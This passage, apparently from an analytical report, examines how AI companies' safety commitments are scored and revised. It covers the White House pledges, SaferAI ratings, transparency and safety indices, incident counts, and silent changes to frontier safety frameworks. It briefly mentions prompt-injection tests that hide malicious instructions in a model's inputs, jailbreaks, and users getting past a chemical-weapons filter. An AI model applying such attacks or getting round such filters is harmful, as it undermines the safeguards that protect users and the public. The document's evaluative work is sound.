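Model-weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments. The average is 17% in the abstract, with 11 of the 16 companies at zero, and 23% in the detailed scores in the longer version of the paper, with ten at zero. Palantir, which may have had no model weights to protect, accounts for the whole difference. The researchers decided that it was not a frontier model developer and gave it a default pass on all three indicators, but the paper's introduction still lists it among the companies that scored zero.

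The 53% average is also a poor measure of technical controls. Only about six of the 30 indicators concern such controls, three on model weights and three on watermarks and tools for recognising AI-generated content. The others mostly cover testing, reporting, sharing information, research and public education. A company could score well on those with few controls in its products, or poorly with many.

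### What a zero means

A company can have a working control and still score zero, since the companies promised to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that full transparency about security could be harmful, since a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief. But they argue that each security indicator was met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

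Secrecy in the areas where it is easiest to justify could account for about a quarter of the shortfall. Of the 480 decisions, 224 were zeros, and 37 of those concerned model-weight security. If companies had a working but undisclosed control in all 37 cases, the average would rise from 53% to 61%. Companies may also be unable to reveal what they tell governments or each other in confidence, which could explain another 21 zeros. Counting those as passes too would bring the average to 65%. This estimate leaves out other work that companies may not have published, such as internal testing.

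The zeros for public reporting, 40 out of 112 decisions, are much stronger evidence. The company had promised to publish something, so finding no publication comes close to showing that it broke the promise. These zeros are still not conclusive, because the researchers may have missed a document or required more than the pledge did. OpenAI, for example, failed the indicator on reporting limitations. Its system card for the model o1 detailed a number of safety challenges, but the researchers did not consider this a comprehensive description of the model's limitations.

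A score of 1 can also mislead. Meta received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues chose to credit constructive steps even when a company also acted against them. They had little alternative with a pledge as broad as "protecting children", but a score of 1 therefore shows only that a company took some relevant step.

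The pledge on bug bounties, which are rewards for outsiders who report weaknesses, has the same problem. A year after the first companies signed, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI developers, said in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* that even a bounty that excludes many issues with models "arguably complies". Google, Microsoft and Meta all had programmes that technically met the pledge but excluded jailbreaks. Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had failed to meet it because its programme excluded issues with its models. Wang and colleagues, using evidence up to the end of 2024, gave OpenAI full marks on the grounds that it had expanded the programme to include them. The programme may have changed in between, or the assessors may have read the same rules differently.

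Public documents often can't settle such questions because they contain so little detail about what a company did. Grant Fergusson of EPIC told Transformer that even when companies claim to have done comprehensive red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), outsiders don't know the results or exactly what the companies tested for.

Disclosure-based scores are therefore better at showing where the public lacks evidence than at showing how many controls are missing. Their advantages are that anyone can check the quotation behind a score, and that a company that thinks its score is unfair can improve it by publishing more. But a score that rises from one year to the next is hard to interpret, because the company may have added controls or may only have published more about the ones it already had. The White House study avoids this problem because it scores companies at a single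 date, but that also means it can't show whether the gap is widening.

### Pledges that did not fit the companies

The 16 signatories accepted essentially the same commitments, though their businesses are very different. Anthropic trains large models and sells access to them, while Palantir mainly builds software platforms around AI. A pledge to protect model weights matters far more for a company like Anthropic than for one with no weights of its own. Stability AI, which scored zero on model-weight security, releases its models' weights openly, so the pledge applies to them only before release.

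Watermarking had the highest average score of any commitment, at 92%, and 14 companies received full marks. But eight of the 16 companies don't make models that produce audio or images, and Wang and colleagues gave them the points by default. The companies that do make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment. The researchers did not test whether the watermarks work.

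Together with Palantir's three for model weights, these default passes account for 35 of the 256 points that the companies earned. Without the cases where the pledge did not apply, the overall pass rate falls from 53% to about 50%. Palantir is affected most, because seven of its 14 points in the detailed scores were for things it had no occasion to do.

The scope of the pledges also changed between signings. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available, including GPT-4, while the September version covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model as of the end of 2024, which makes the companies easier to compare. But a July signatory could object to a low score by arguing that its flagship was never powerful enough for the pledge to apply.

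The researchers make three recommendations for future commitments:

- Each commitment should name a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company has met it.
- Governments should tailor commitments to individual companies or to a layer of the supply chain, such as those that train models.
- Companies should have to account publicly for what they did, for instance in a report six months after signing.

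There is precedent for this. The White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse gave Meta and Microsoft different duties because they run different platforms. Anthropic already has a web page that lists its commitments next to the actions it says it has taken on each.

Public reporting would help most with scores of zero, because a company would have to say whether it has a control even if it keeps the details private. But reporting alone would not be enough. Wang and colleagues found that eight companies had already published material about how they were meeting the pledges, and the researchers disagreed with some of it. Meta claimed to have fulfilled the commitment on information sharing by publishing documents about its models, but the researchers counted only information that goes beyond what is public. They eventually gave Meta credit for its membership in the Frontier Model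 Forum instead. The evidence required has to be settled in advance so that companies don't each judge themselves by their own interpretation of a pledge.

### Grading the promise instead of its fulfilment

Frontier safety frameworks are longer and more detailed than the White House pledges, which might make them easier to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by SaferAI, examines what 12 of them commit their developers to. It divides 65 weighted criteria into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them (through safeguards, for example) and governing the whole process. A framework's score on each criterion ranges from 0%, if it doesn't mention the matter, to 100%, if it meets the highest possible standard. Firm wording scores higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

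The scores are very low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. G42 came third at 24%, and the study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework.

The low scores are partly due to the high standard. SaferAI took its criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and describes them as aspirational. One criterion requires a developer to state the most risk it will accept in each area, which for biological weapons could be a number of deaths. All 12 developers scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate. But the standard doesn't fully explain the low scores, because a framework that matched the highest existing score on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Developers could therefore make much stronger commitments by copying each other.

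Eight companies appear in both studies:

| Company | White House pledges, evidence to end of 2024 | Frontier safety framework |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% |
| Google | 77% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% |
| Meta | 67% | 21% |
| Nvidia | 50% | 16% |
| Cohere | 43% | 8% |

The first column of this table shows how much of a promise a company has publicly documented keeping. The second shows how much it promised, compared with what SaferAI thinks it should have promised. Because the columns measure different things, the table doesn't show that the companies' performance collapsed between the two studies. In the terms introduced earlier, the White House study is an attempt to measure S − I, the promised controls that are missing. SaferAI's study is closer to R − S, the required controls that nobody promised. Both are parts of the adequacy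 gap, but one can't add the percentages, because the two studies use different lists and many of the items on both are not technical controls.

The companies nevertheless rank in a similar order in both columns. This might mean that companies with better safety practices also make better promises. It might equally mean that some companies publish more detailed documents than others, which would raise their scores in both studies. Other assessments, which cover more than the framework, rank the companies differently. For example, Meta scores slightly higher than Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ratings but lower in the AI Safety Index.

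SaferAI grades only the text of a developer's framework, so the score doesn't fall when the developer breaks a promise. xAI committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results, then released its model Grok 4 without a model card, where developers normally report them. The promise still counts in xAI's favour. The ratings also leave out six companies, including Mistral AI and Inflection, that had committed to publishing a framework but had not done so when SaferAI made its assessment. The average score for published frameworks therefore makes the industry look somewhat better than it is.

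The same method can't detect a badly designed control. A developer scores well for defining capability thresholds even if it sets them so high that a dangerous model wouldn't reach them. It also scores well for promising an outside audit even if it chooses an auditor with no relevant expertise.

### Why a vague promise is hard to break

Under Google DeepMind's framework, safety measures for a released model "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Nothing the company did or failed to do would clearly breach this commitment. If monitoring found that users could get past a filter on questions about chemical weapons, and the company left the filter as it was, an outsider alleging a breach would have to prove that somebody had deemed an update necessary. Even then, the word "may" allows the company to make an update but does not require it to.

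By contrast, Anthropic has committed to notify a relevant authority if a model requires stronger protections than the company's ASL-2 security standard. The event and the required action are both definite, so someone with access to the company's records could establish whether the event happened and whether the company sent the notice. A claim by the company that it had complied could therefore be false, though outsiders without that access might never know.

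Wording a promise less clearly can therefore make a developer's implementation gap look smaller, as can deleting the promise. Most of the frameworks covered in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* hedge significant commitments this way, so counting proven breaches would favour their developers over one that made firm commitments and missed a few.

The law may make this worse. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate them. According to the study, however, it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. If companies can be fined for breaking their own promises, their lawyers are likely to advise them not to make definite ones. The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, is a partial remedy. Signatories must give the authorities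 a framework that meets specified criteria, so they have less freedom to leave out definite commitments.

### Who checks from inside

An independent auditor with access to a company's systems and records could tell whether a control is missing or only undisclosed, but few developers have committed to giving auditors that access.

G42 makes the strongest promise, an annual external audit of its compliance with its framework. Anthropic commits to a third-party review about once a year, but limits it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could confirm that Anthropic carried out a required assessment without judging its quality. OpenAI provides for outsiders to validate its security controls and stress-test its safeguards, but does not commit to an audit of its compliance with the framework as a whole. Several other developers say only that they might involve outside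 experts.

Internal auditors are rarer still. Seven of the 12 frameworks, including those of OpenAI, Meta and Amazon, score zero on internal audit. None of the 12 developers commits to letting outside evaluators report independently and without suppression, so even a developer that invites evaluators in can still decide what the public hears from them. These scores are again for promises. A framework that provides for an annual audit shows that the developer intends to have one, but an outsider would need to see the auditor's report to know whether the audit took place and what it found.

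## Repeated scorecards and what their trends show

Two groups have scored AI developers repeatedly. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions of its AI Safety Index since 2024. Average scores fell in the latest edition of each. A public database of AI incidents also recorded more cases in 2025 than in 2024. All three series seem to show things getting worse, but in each, something other than the companies' safeguards also changed.

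### How much of the fall in transparency is real

A foundation model is a large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, that developers can adapt to many uses. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores each company out of 100, with one point for each item it discloses about its flagship model, from the sources of its training data to how the company enforces its usage rules. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) conclude that the earlier progress "has deteriorated".

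| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.7 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Companies | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who compiled the information | The researchers | The companies | Seven companies, and the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | The same 100 | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted from old ones, 55 new |

The 2024 rise is easier to interpret because the indicators stayed the same. This time, however, companies submitted their own reports, which disclosed previously unpublished information on 16.6 indicators on average. These disclosures explain much of the 21-point rise. The public learned more, but companies could earn points without changing their practices. Several, for example, clarified that they used no human labour to create training data.

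In 2025 the questions, the companies and the way of gathering information all changed. Four of the 13 companies (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) were not in the 2024 edition. They averaged about 22, while the nine returning companies averaged about 49. Adding the newcomers therefore accounts for roughly half of the 17-point fall in the average score. Part of the rest may be due to the five companies that dropped out.

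The new questions matter even more, because only nine questions stayed the same. Each is worth one point, so no company can have lost more than nine points on them. At least eight points of the fall in the average must therefore come from the other 91 questions. The like-for-like fall is between zero and nine points, and the totals don't narrow that range.

The same calculation works for individual companies. Meta lost 29 points, at least 20 of them because of new or altered questions. Mistral lost 37, at least 28 of them for the same reason. Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost only 2, 5 and 6 points, which is little enough that the losses could be entirely real or entirely due to the new or altered questions.

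Wan and colleagues had good reasons for changing the indicators. A company could previously earn a point with "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", even if it said only that a language model generates text. It now has to list the capabilities it specifically worked on in the later stages of training. Other changes made points easier to get. A company can name its five largest data sources instead of all of them, and can sometimes earn a point by saying that a supplier holds the missing information. The researchers had planned such revisions from the beginning, and *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) said that future versions would adjust the indicators as AI and AI policy changed. An index has to change to keep measuring what matters, but replacing half its indicators removes most of its value as a time series.

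The scores also depend on whether companies take part. All 14 companies in the 2024 edition wrote reports, but only seven did so in 2025, with Anthropic and Mistral among those that stopped. For the six companies without reports, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent, which found relevant information that the human team had overlooked on between 8 and 17 indicators per company. The researchers then sent every company its draft score, and the resulting corrections and new disclosures raised scores by 9.7 points on average, more than Amazon, Anthropic or Google lost between editions.

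Some of the decline is real, though. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of training its flagship model, but it did not in 2025. Wan and colleagues also found that fewer companies described the stages of their models' training than in previous editions.

Even a consistent series would measure transparency rather than the implementation gap. About a third of the 2025 indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, computing power and money. A company that stops publishing its energy use, for example, becomes less transparent without removing a safeguard.

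Results were mixed on the indicators that do concern safeguards. Eight of the 13 companies disclosed measures to protect their model weights from theft. Wan and colleagues contrast this with the White House study, which found less public evidence on weight security, and attribute the better result partly to disclosures that companies made for the index. The two studies also covered different companies and used different criteria, so the difference doesn't establish that security improved. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of whether their models' safeguards work, and no company published enough for outsiders to repeat them.

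When studies base their scores on disclosures, a fall in transparency can make the implementation gap appear to widen, even if every control is still running.

### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index assesses more directly how safely companies behave. Its first four editions covered six companies in November 2024, seven in July 2025, eight in December 2025 and nine in July 2026. OpenAI overtook Google DeepMind in the July 2025 edition, as Hardin (2025) announced for the institute in *Google DeepMind Falls Behind OpenAI in Latest Safety Review*. At the start of December 2026, the July 2026 edition was still the latest on the institute's website.

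The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators across these domains up to 3 June 2026, using public documents, press reports and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the domains closest to their own fields, on a scale from A+ (4.3) to F (0). A company's score in a domain is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of its six domain scores.

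The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) used the same six domains, so the last two editions can be set side by side:

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | −0.01 |
| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | −0.03 |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | −0.07 |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | +0.22 |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) | −0.24 |
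| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) | −0.11 |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | −0.52 |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | −0.55 |
| Mistral | not included | F (0.33) | |

The average score across all companies fell from 1.56 to 1.27, but more than two-fifths of that drop comes from adding Mistral, which had the lowest score. The average for the eight companies in both editions fell only to 1.39.

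The three leading companies' grades barely moved, while xAI and DeepSeek lost about half a grade each, so the distance between the best and worst companies widened. Cumming (2025), in *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, had similarly written that top performers in the December edition "widen the gap", referring to their lead over other companies, not to the distance between promises and controls.

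Letter grades can make small changes look large. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C because its score fell by 0.03, just past the boundary at 2.3. Its grade is still C+ in the text of the full report but C in the tables, which fits the boundary. The key findings are also loosely worded on existential safety, the domain that covers plans for controlling AI systems at least as capable as humans. It is true that no company exceeds a C-, as the findings have it, but the highest grade in the tables is a D+, shared by Anthropic and OpenAI, and six of the nine companies got an F.

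Thirty-five of the 37 indicators came from the previous edition, which makes these scores much more comparable across editions than those of the transparency index. The two new indicators, on military use and companies' responses to serious incidents, are both in the current harms domain, so a change in that domain's grade may come from the added indicators.

The reviewers' discretion is a bigger problem for comparisons over time. The institute does not fix the weight of each indicator within a domain, so a reviewer can decide that one matters more than all the others. Suppose four reviewers grade a domain and one lowers a company's grade from B to C. The domain score falls by 0.25 and the overall score by 0.04, which is more than Anthropic's or OpenAI's overall score changed. The panel was largely the same as in December, with one new member. But the institute keeps individual grades confidential,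 so outsiders can't calculate how much scores would have changed if only the returning reviewers had graded.

Reviewers must also decide how to grade companies that publish little. DeepSeek's grade for governance and accountability fell from D to F, although the four indicators had not changed. For companies near the bottom, the grade rested largely on a lack of evidence. Some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, while others noted that there were also no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers. The grade may have fallen because DeepSeek's governance got worse, or because reviewers became less patient with its lack of disclosure.

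### What the grades compare

The reviewers grade companies against absolute standards of good practice, not against what each company promised, so the index comes closer to measuring the adequacy gap than the implementation gap. A reviewer might reasonably give a C to the same safeguards that earned a B last year because the company's new model is more dangerous. Since a grade depends on both the controls a company has and the controls it needs, a change in the grade doesn't show which of the two changed.

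The grades for safety frameworks show how little the index measures broken or weakened promises. Anthropic's grade in that domain rose from C+ to B-, and reviewers judged its framework the most detailed, with definitions, thresholds and provision for outside reviews. But in the same edition, one reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A framework can evidently become more thorough and less binding at the same time, and a single grade covering both can still rise. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) accurately reported the reviewers' concern about pledges, but the leading companies' scores don't reflect such a retreat.

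Mistral had not published its promised safety framework at the time of SaferAI's 2025 assessment, and the Future of Life Institute found that it still had none in June 2026. This shows that the gap persisted, not that it widened.

The institute also concludes that "safety rhetoric outpaces revealed behavior" at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and that stated commitments are therefore an unreliable guide to practice. Its evidence is mostly about politics. OpenAI opposed SB-53, the California law on safety frameworks, and reversed its position on legislation in Illinois within a month. Reviewers contrasted public statements by Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, with Google's conduct, which they considered "largely uncooperative on policy". Elon Musk had supported an earlier California bill, but xAI was silent on most policy questions.

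These are fair reasons to doubt a company's statements, but lobbying for or against a safety law doesn't show whether a company has the filters it promised. The finding also describes a discrepancy only in the first half of 2026. "Outpaces" suggests a trend, but the institute has no series of measurements to show whether the discrepancy has grown.

The index does report on some practices directly. No company had run a controlled trial on its current flagship model to measure how much the model helps people cause harm. OpenAI disclosed that some external testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. But the index omits one of the most important technical controls, the protection of model weights, because the institute believes companies rarely disclose enough about it. The institute also can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume official reports are truthful.

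The Future of Life Institute wants the index to create "reputational pressure" on companies, and some of the indicators reflect the institute's own positions, so it is not a neutral observer. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. The panel includes the founders of Encode, an advocacy group, and of Evitable, along with academics who have publicly warned about AI. One reviewer, David Krueger, called companies' lack of progress towards credible safety plans "scandalous".

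A demanding panel will give lower grades than a lenient one. This affects any estimate of how badly companies are doing, but it affects the trend less if the panel is equally demanding each time. That is difficult to test with four editions and a changing set of companies.

### Why more incidents need not mean a wider gap

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of AI systems causing harm or nearly doing so. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55% increase, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). Although this is the most dramatic of the three trends, it provides the least information about either gap.

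AI use was also growing. The number of incidents per use stayed the same if people used AI systems 55% more in 2025 than in 2024, and fell by 22% if use doubled. Working out which happened would require figures for how much people use each system, but Wan and colleagues found that no company publishes detailed usage figures for its flagship model. The incident count also depends on journalists and others noticing and reporting incidents, so more attention to AI can raise the count even when nothing else has changed.

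An incident also doesn't show whether a control was missing or whether anyone had promised it. Suppose a fraudster copies someone's voice with a free model whose developer never promised any safeguards. The incident count rises by one, but the implementation gap doesn't change. Neither does the adequacy gap, because the safeguard was already missing the year before. If a company quietly switches off a filter it had promised and nobody exploits the weakness that year, both gaps widen but the count doesn't change.

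The total also doesn't distinguish a chatbot's embarrassing answer from a death, so it could fall in a year when harm rose, if incidents were fewer but much more serious. The database is more useful as a list of cases to investigate. For each, an investigator can ask which control would have prevented the harm, whether the developer had promised it, and whether it was in place.

### What would have to stay the same

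None of the three series can show whether the implementation gap is widening, because none scores the same promises from the same companies against the same criteria on at least two dates.

Researchers would have to use the list of promises in force at the start. If a company later deleted a promise, they would keep it on the list and record both the deletion and whether the control was still in place. The White House pledges would be a reasonable starting point, since Wang and colleagues have already written criteria for them and scored the signatories. A second round with the same criteria could at least show which public evidence had appeared or disappeared.

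A scorecard could add new companies over time, but the trend would have to be calculated from the companies scored in every round. It would need to report companies that dropped out separately, since those with the most to hide may be the first to stop cooperating.

Criteria sometimes have to change, as the transparency index illustrates. Researchers can then score one year under both the old and the new criteria. Suppose a company scores 60 in the first year, and in the second year scores 55 under the old criteria and 40 under the new ones. Its score fell five points under the same criteria, and the other 15 points of the drop come from the change of criteria. Scoring twice takes more work in the year of the change, but it lets the series continue.

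Automated tests are easier to repeat than expert grades. Gray Swan, an AI safety company, recently launched a tracker that runs 17 benchmarks on models from different developers, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. In one test, attackers hide malicious instructions in the material a model is processing. Within 15 attacks, they compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and one of Nvidia's open models 94.3% of the time. The tracker is too new to show a trend, but Gray Swan will be able to compare later models with these if it keeps the tests the same. However, attackers are becoming more sophisticated, so a model could keep a good score on old attacks while becoming easier to compromise in practice.

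Capability is the hardest variable to hold fixed because developers keep replacing their flagship models with stronger ones. Researchers could compare two successive models from one developer that reached the same capability threshold and therefore required the same controls. If the later model had fewer of those controls, the developer had become worse at keeping its promises at that level. Researchers could then test whether the gap widens as systems become more capable, which no existing scorecard can do, by checking whether models above a threshold lack a larger share of their required controls than models below it.

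## How the commitments themselves have been revised

Companies keep revising their promises, which makes it hard to score them against a fixed list. Anthropic published nine versions of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, between September 2023 and July 2026. A company can delete a promise it is about to break, and someone who reads only the current version won't know the promise ever existed. *Silent Revision*, by Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute, provides the most systematic evidence on these changes. It compares successive versions of developers' frameworks, one commitment at a time.

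### How the study traces a promise

Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and whatever each developer had published about its revisions. Seven developers had issued at least two labelled versions, which gave 19 pairs of consecutive versions. Zhu traced twelve of these pairs. Anthropic had published a redline (a marked-up copy showing every edit) for five of the others, so Zhu counted no changes in those five as silent.

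For each pair of versions, Zhu listed the commitments in the earlier one and looked for a counterpart to each in the later one, then searched the later version for commitments that had no predecessor. This produced 710 entries. Zhu classified each commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed, added, or relocated to a companion document or a non-binding section. Rewording did not count as a material change if it left the force of the commitment unchanged.

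Zhu then asked what people would learn if they read only the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or an announcement. Would they know that this commitment had changed, and in which direction? These three cases received different answers:

| Company | Earlier version | Later version | Company's account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "Do not release" a model at the high-risk threshold | "Deploy with mitigations" | The changelog states the switch | Announced |
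| Microsoft | Discuss improvements to the framework every six months | At least every twelve months | The changelog mentions "adjusting the update cadence", but not that reviews may become rarer | Partially announced |
| OpenAI | "Continue to enable external research and government access" | A discretionary clause on third-party evaluation | None of the changelog's twelve items mentions it | Silent |

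The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the company's account does not identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways:

- strict rate = (silent + partially announced) / all material changes
- lenient rate = silent / all material changes

OpenAI's April 2025 revision contained 42 material changes. The company announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not mention 10. The strict rate, which counts partially announced changes as unannounced, is therefore 57% (24/42), and the lenient rate is 24% (10/42).

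### What a changelog leaves out

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account from the company. They contained 392 material changes, of which 64% were silent on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The rates differ because only the strict reading counts partially announced changes, about a third of the total, as silent. For these, the company named the subject that had changed but did not say how it had changed.

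xAI made the other four revisions and published no account of any of them. Zhu leaves them out of the rates. Counting their 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

Zhu also counted by section of the document, treating a section as announced if the company had announced any change in it. This more generous count addresses the possible objection that nobody expects a changelog to cover every altered sentence. Even so, 49% of the altered sections were unannounced on the strict reading and 20% on the lenient one.

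Longer accounts were not much more informative. Anthropic published about 14,000 words on version 3.0 of its policy but, on the strict reading, did not mention 67% of the material changes. Microsoft's 291-word account omitted the largest share, 86%. Google DeepMind's account of its version 3.1 was only slightly longer and omitted the smallest share, 48%. The share omitted tended to be lower when companies listed more separate items, although eight revisions are too few to establish this.

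Publishing a redline, which marks the changes between versions, solves most of the problem of unmentioned changes. Zhu checked the redline from version 3.0 to 3.1 of Anthropic's policy and found that it marked all five material changes. On the strict reading, the two prose summaries that Anthropic published alongside it omitted two of the five. Anthropic is the only company in the study that publishes redlines, but it did not publish one for version 3.0, its largest revision. One of the changes it never mentioned was the removal of a promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards.

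Companies sometimes edit their commitments without changing the version number. Zhu found nine files that had been replaced this way, mostly with trivial differences. But Meta had deleted the words "match or" from the scope of its framework, so it no longer covered models that only equalled the most capable ones in existence.

### Which way the promises moved

Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. This is 75%, and it is the study's most striking result. (The counts for individual revisions add up to 307, but the percentage is the same.)

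| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
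| Microsoft 1 to February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | – | – |

The 75% excludes the 173 new commitments that the companies added. If these count as strengthening a framework, 250 changes strengthened the frameworks and 230 weakened them. That is much less one-sided, though a new promise does not necessarily make up for a lost one, and a third of the additions come from Meta's revision. The count of Naver's additions is also too high, because its first framework is public only as a summary.

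Three of the twelve revisions did not mainly weaken existing commitments: Meta's, Google DeepMind's from version 3.0 to 3.1, and a small one by xAI in late 2025. Google DeepMind's previous revision had mostly weakened its commitments, so a company's revisions don't always go in the same direction.

The coding rules also raise the figure slightly. When a commitment became stronger in one respect and weaker in another, Zhu counted it as weakened. Without these 54 mixed cases, the share falls from 75% to 70%.

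Companies were less open about weakening a commitment than about strengthening one. On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the shares were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%. Companies therefore mentioned the subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to say how the weakened commitment had changed.

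This difference appeared in seven of the eight revisions that came with a description of the changes, though some of those comparisons are based on very few changes. OpenAI's revision, for example, contained only two that strengthened its commitments. Zhu thinks the pattern fits Meyer and Rowan's account of decoupling but draws no conclusion about intent. Changelog writers may simply be more eager to describe what they have just built.

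### How far to trust the coding

No other person coded the documents independently. The second coders were all versions of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, and Anthropic's own policy accounts for about a third of the material changes in the study. The results show no obvious favouritism, since leaving Anthropic out would lower the share of weakenings from 75% to 67%, but a check by people or by another company's model would be more convincing.

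The strict rate is more reliable than the lenient one. After repeat runs of the coding disagreed with some of the original results, Zhu re-examined 249 entries. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, but the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. The hard part is deciding whether a vague changelog line identifies a change. On entries where this question arose, two other Claude models' chance-corrected agreement with Zhu was only about 0.6, below the level usually required for even tentative conclusions. On a sample of 50 entries, however, the models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, close to Zhu's 58%.

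Even matching a promise to its later version requires judgment. In February 2025, xAI committed to having outsiders test its safeguards. In one sentence of the August version, xAI says only that it "may also provide" outside testers with unredacted versions of its publications. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* treats this sentence as what remained of the testing promise. Zhu treats it as a separate commitment about disclosure and matches the testing promise to a different one. Both studies conclude that xAI weakened the promise, so the disagreement affects the count of revisions more than their direction.

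Zhu has no comparable figures for other industries, so we cannot tell whether 64% is unusual. The count also gives every change the same weight. Microsoft's switch to less frequent reviews and Anthropic's abandonment of its promise to pause each count as one weakening.

### What became of the promises to pause

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, committed it to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. Version 2.0, in October 2024, was already softer, committing the company to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed safeguards that it could not put in place immediately. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's changelog, which described the company as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

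Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy still included a firm promise to pause, for models in training. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), effective that February, replaced it with promises that depend on competitors. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, currently defined as those that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

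Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment in two cases. The first is when it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to get one. It would then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when all competitors with such models have strong safety measures and Anthropic's own are worse. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor is close behind. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader's precautions also shrink as its lead does.

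Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. Its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped, and some safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. The research organisation RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights, Security Level 5, as "currently not possible".

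The main reason given in the policy is a collective action problem: if one developer pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition" in a statement to Business Insider. The statement directly supports the premise that rivals make promises harder to keep, although a company's explanation for dropping a promise does not prove its motives.

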